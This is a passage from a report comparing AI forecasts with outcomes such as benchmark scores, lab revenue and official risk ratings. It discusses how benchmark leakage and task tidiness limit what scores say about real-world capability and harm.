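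Todd's main explanation is that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated equal gains in percentage points as equally hard, but when scores are low, going from 2% to 4% may take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

This record is good evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, but weaker evidence that they underestimated underlying ability. If leaked tasks inflated the later scores, forecasts would look too cautious even if real ability had grown as expected. Outcomes that leakage can't inflate help to show whether ability also grew faster than expected. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054, but OpenAI published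 an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue passed $100 billion by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

Forecasts erred in both directions. Todd's own revenue forecast may prove too high, and progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid development. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment or economic output so far were right. On balance, flaws in the benchmarks haven't led forecasters to expect too much, although the effects of tight budgets and leaked tasks may have partly offset each other.

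### From a forecast to real harm

Reaching a threshold on a benchmark may change little outside the benchmark. By the end of 2025, the best agent had passed the human expert baseline on RE-Bench, which METR built to track the automation of AI research. Yet the newer models in the NanoGPT test, working alone, found only one or two improvements as large as those people usually contribute. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on programs with millions of lines of code. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

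The expected harm from an attack depends on how many people attempt it, how often they succeed against real defences, and how much damage each success does. A hacking benchmark provides partial evidence about the success rate. It doesn't measure how many criminals can get a model without safeguards, whether defenders notice the intrusion, or whether defenders are using the same models to fix their systems first.

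Official risk ratings take more of this into account, and they too have risen faster than forecasters expected. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high that year, and it did. A high rating means the company judges that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create such a threat, and it isn't a measure of actual attacks.

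Harm could also come before an agent's time horizon reaches the chosen threshold. The horizon measures what an agent does alone, but an attacker can choose the target, correct the agent's mistakes and take over when it gets stuck. Forecasting this kind of harm requires tests of people working with agents. METR's pilot suggests that better models speed up such teams too.
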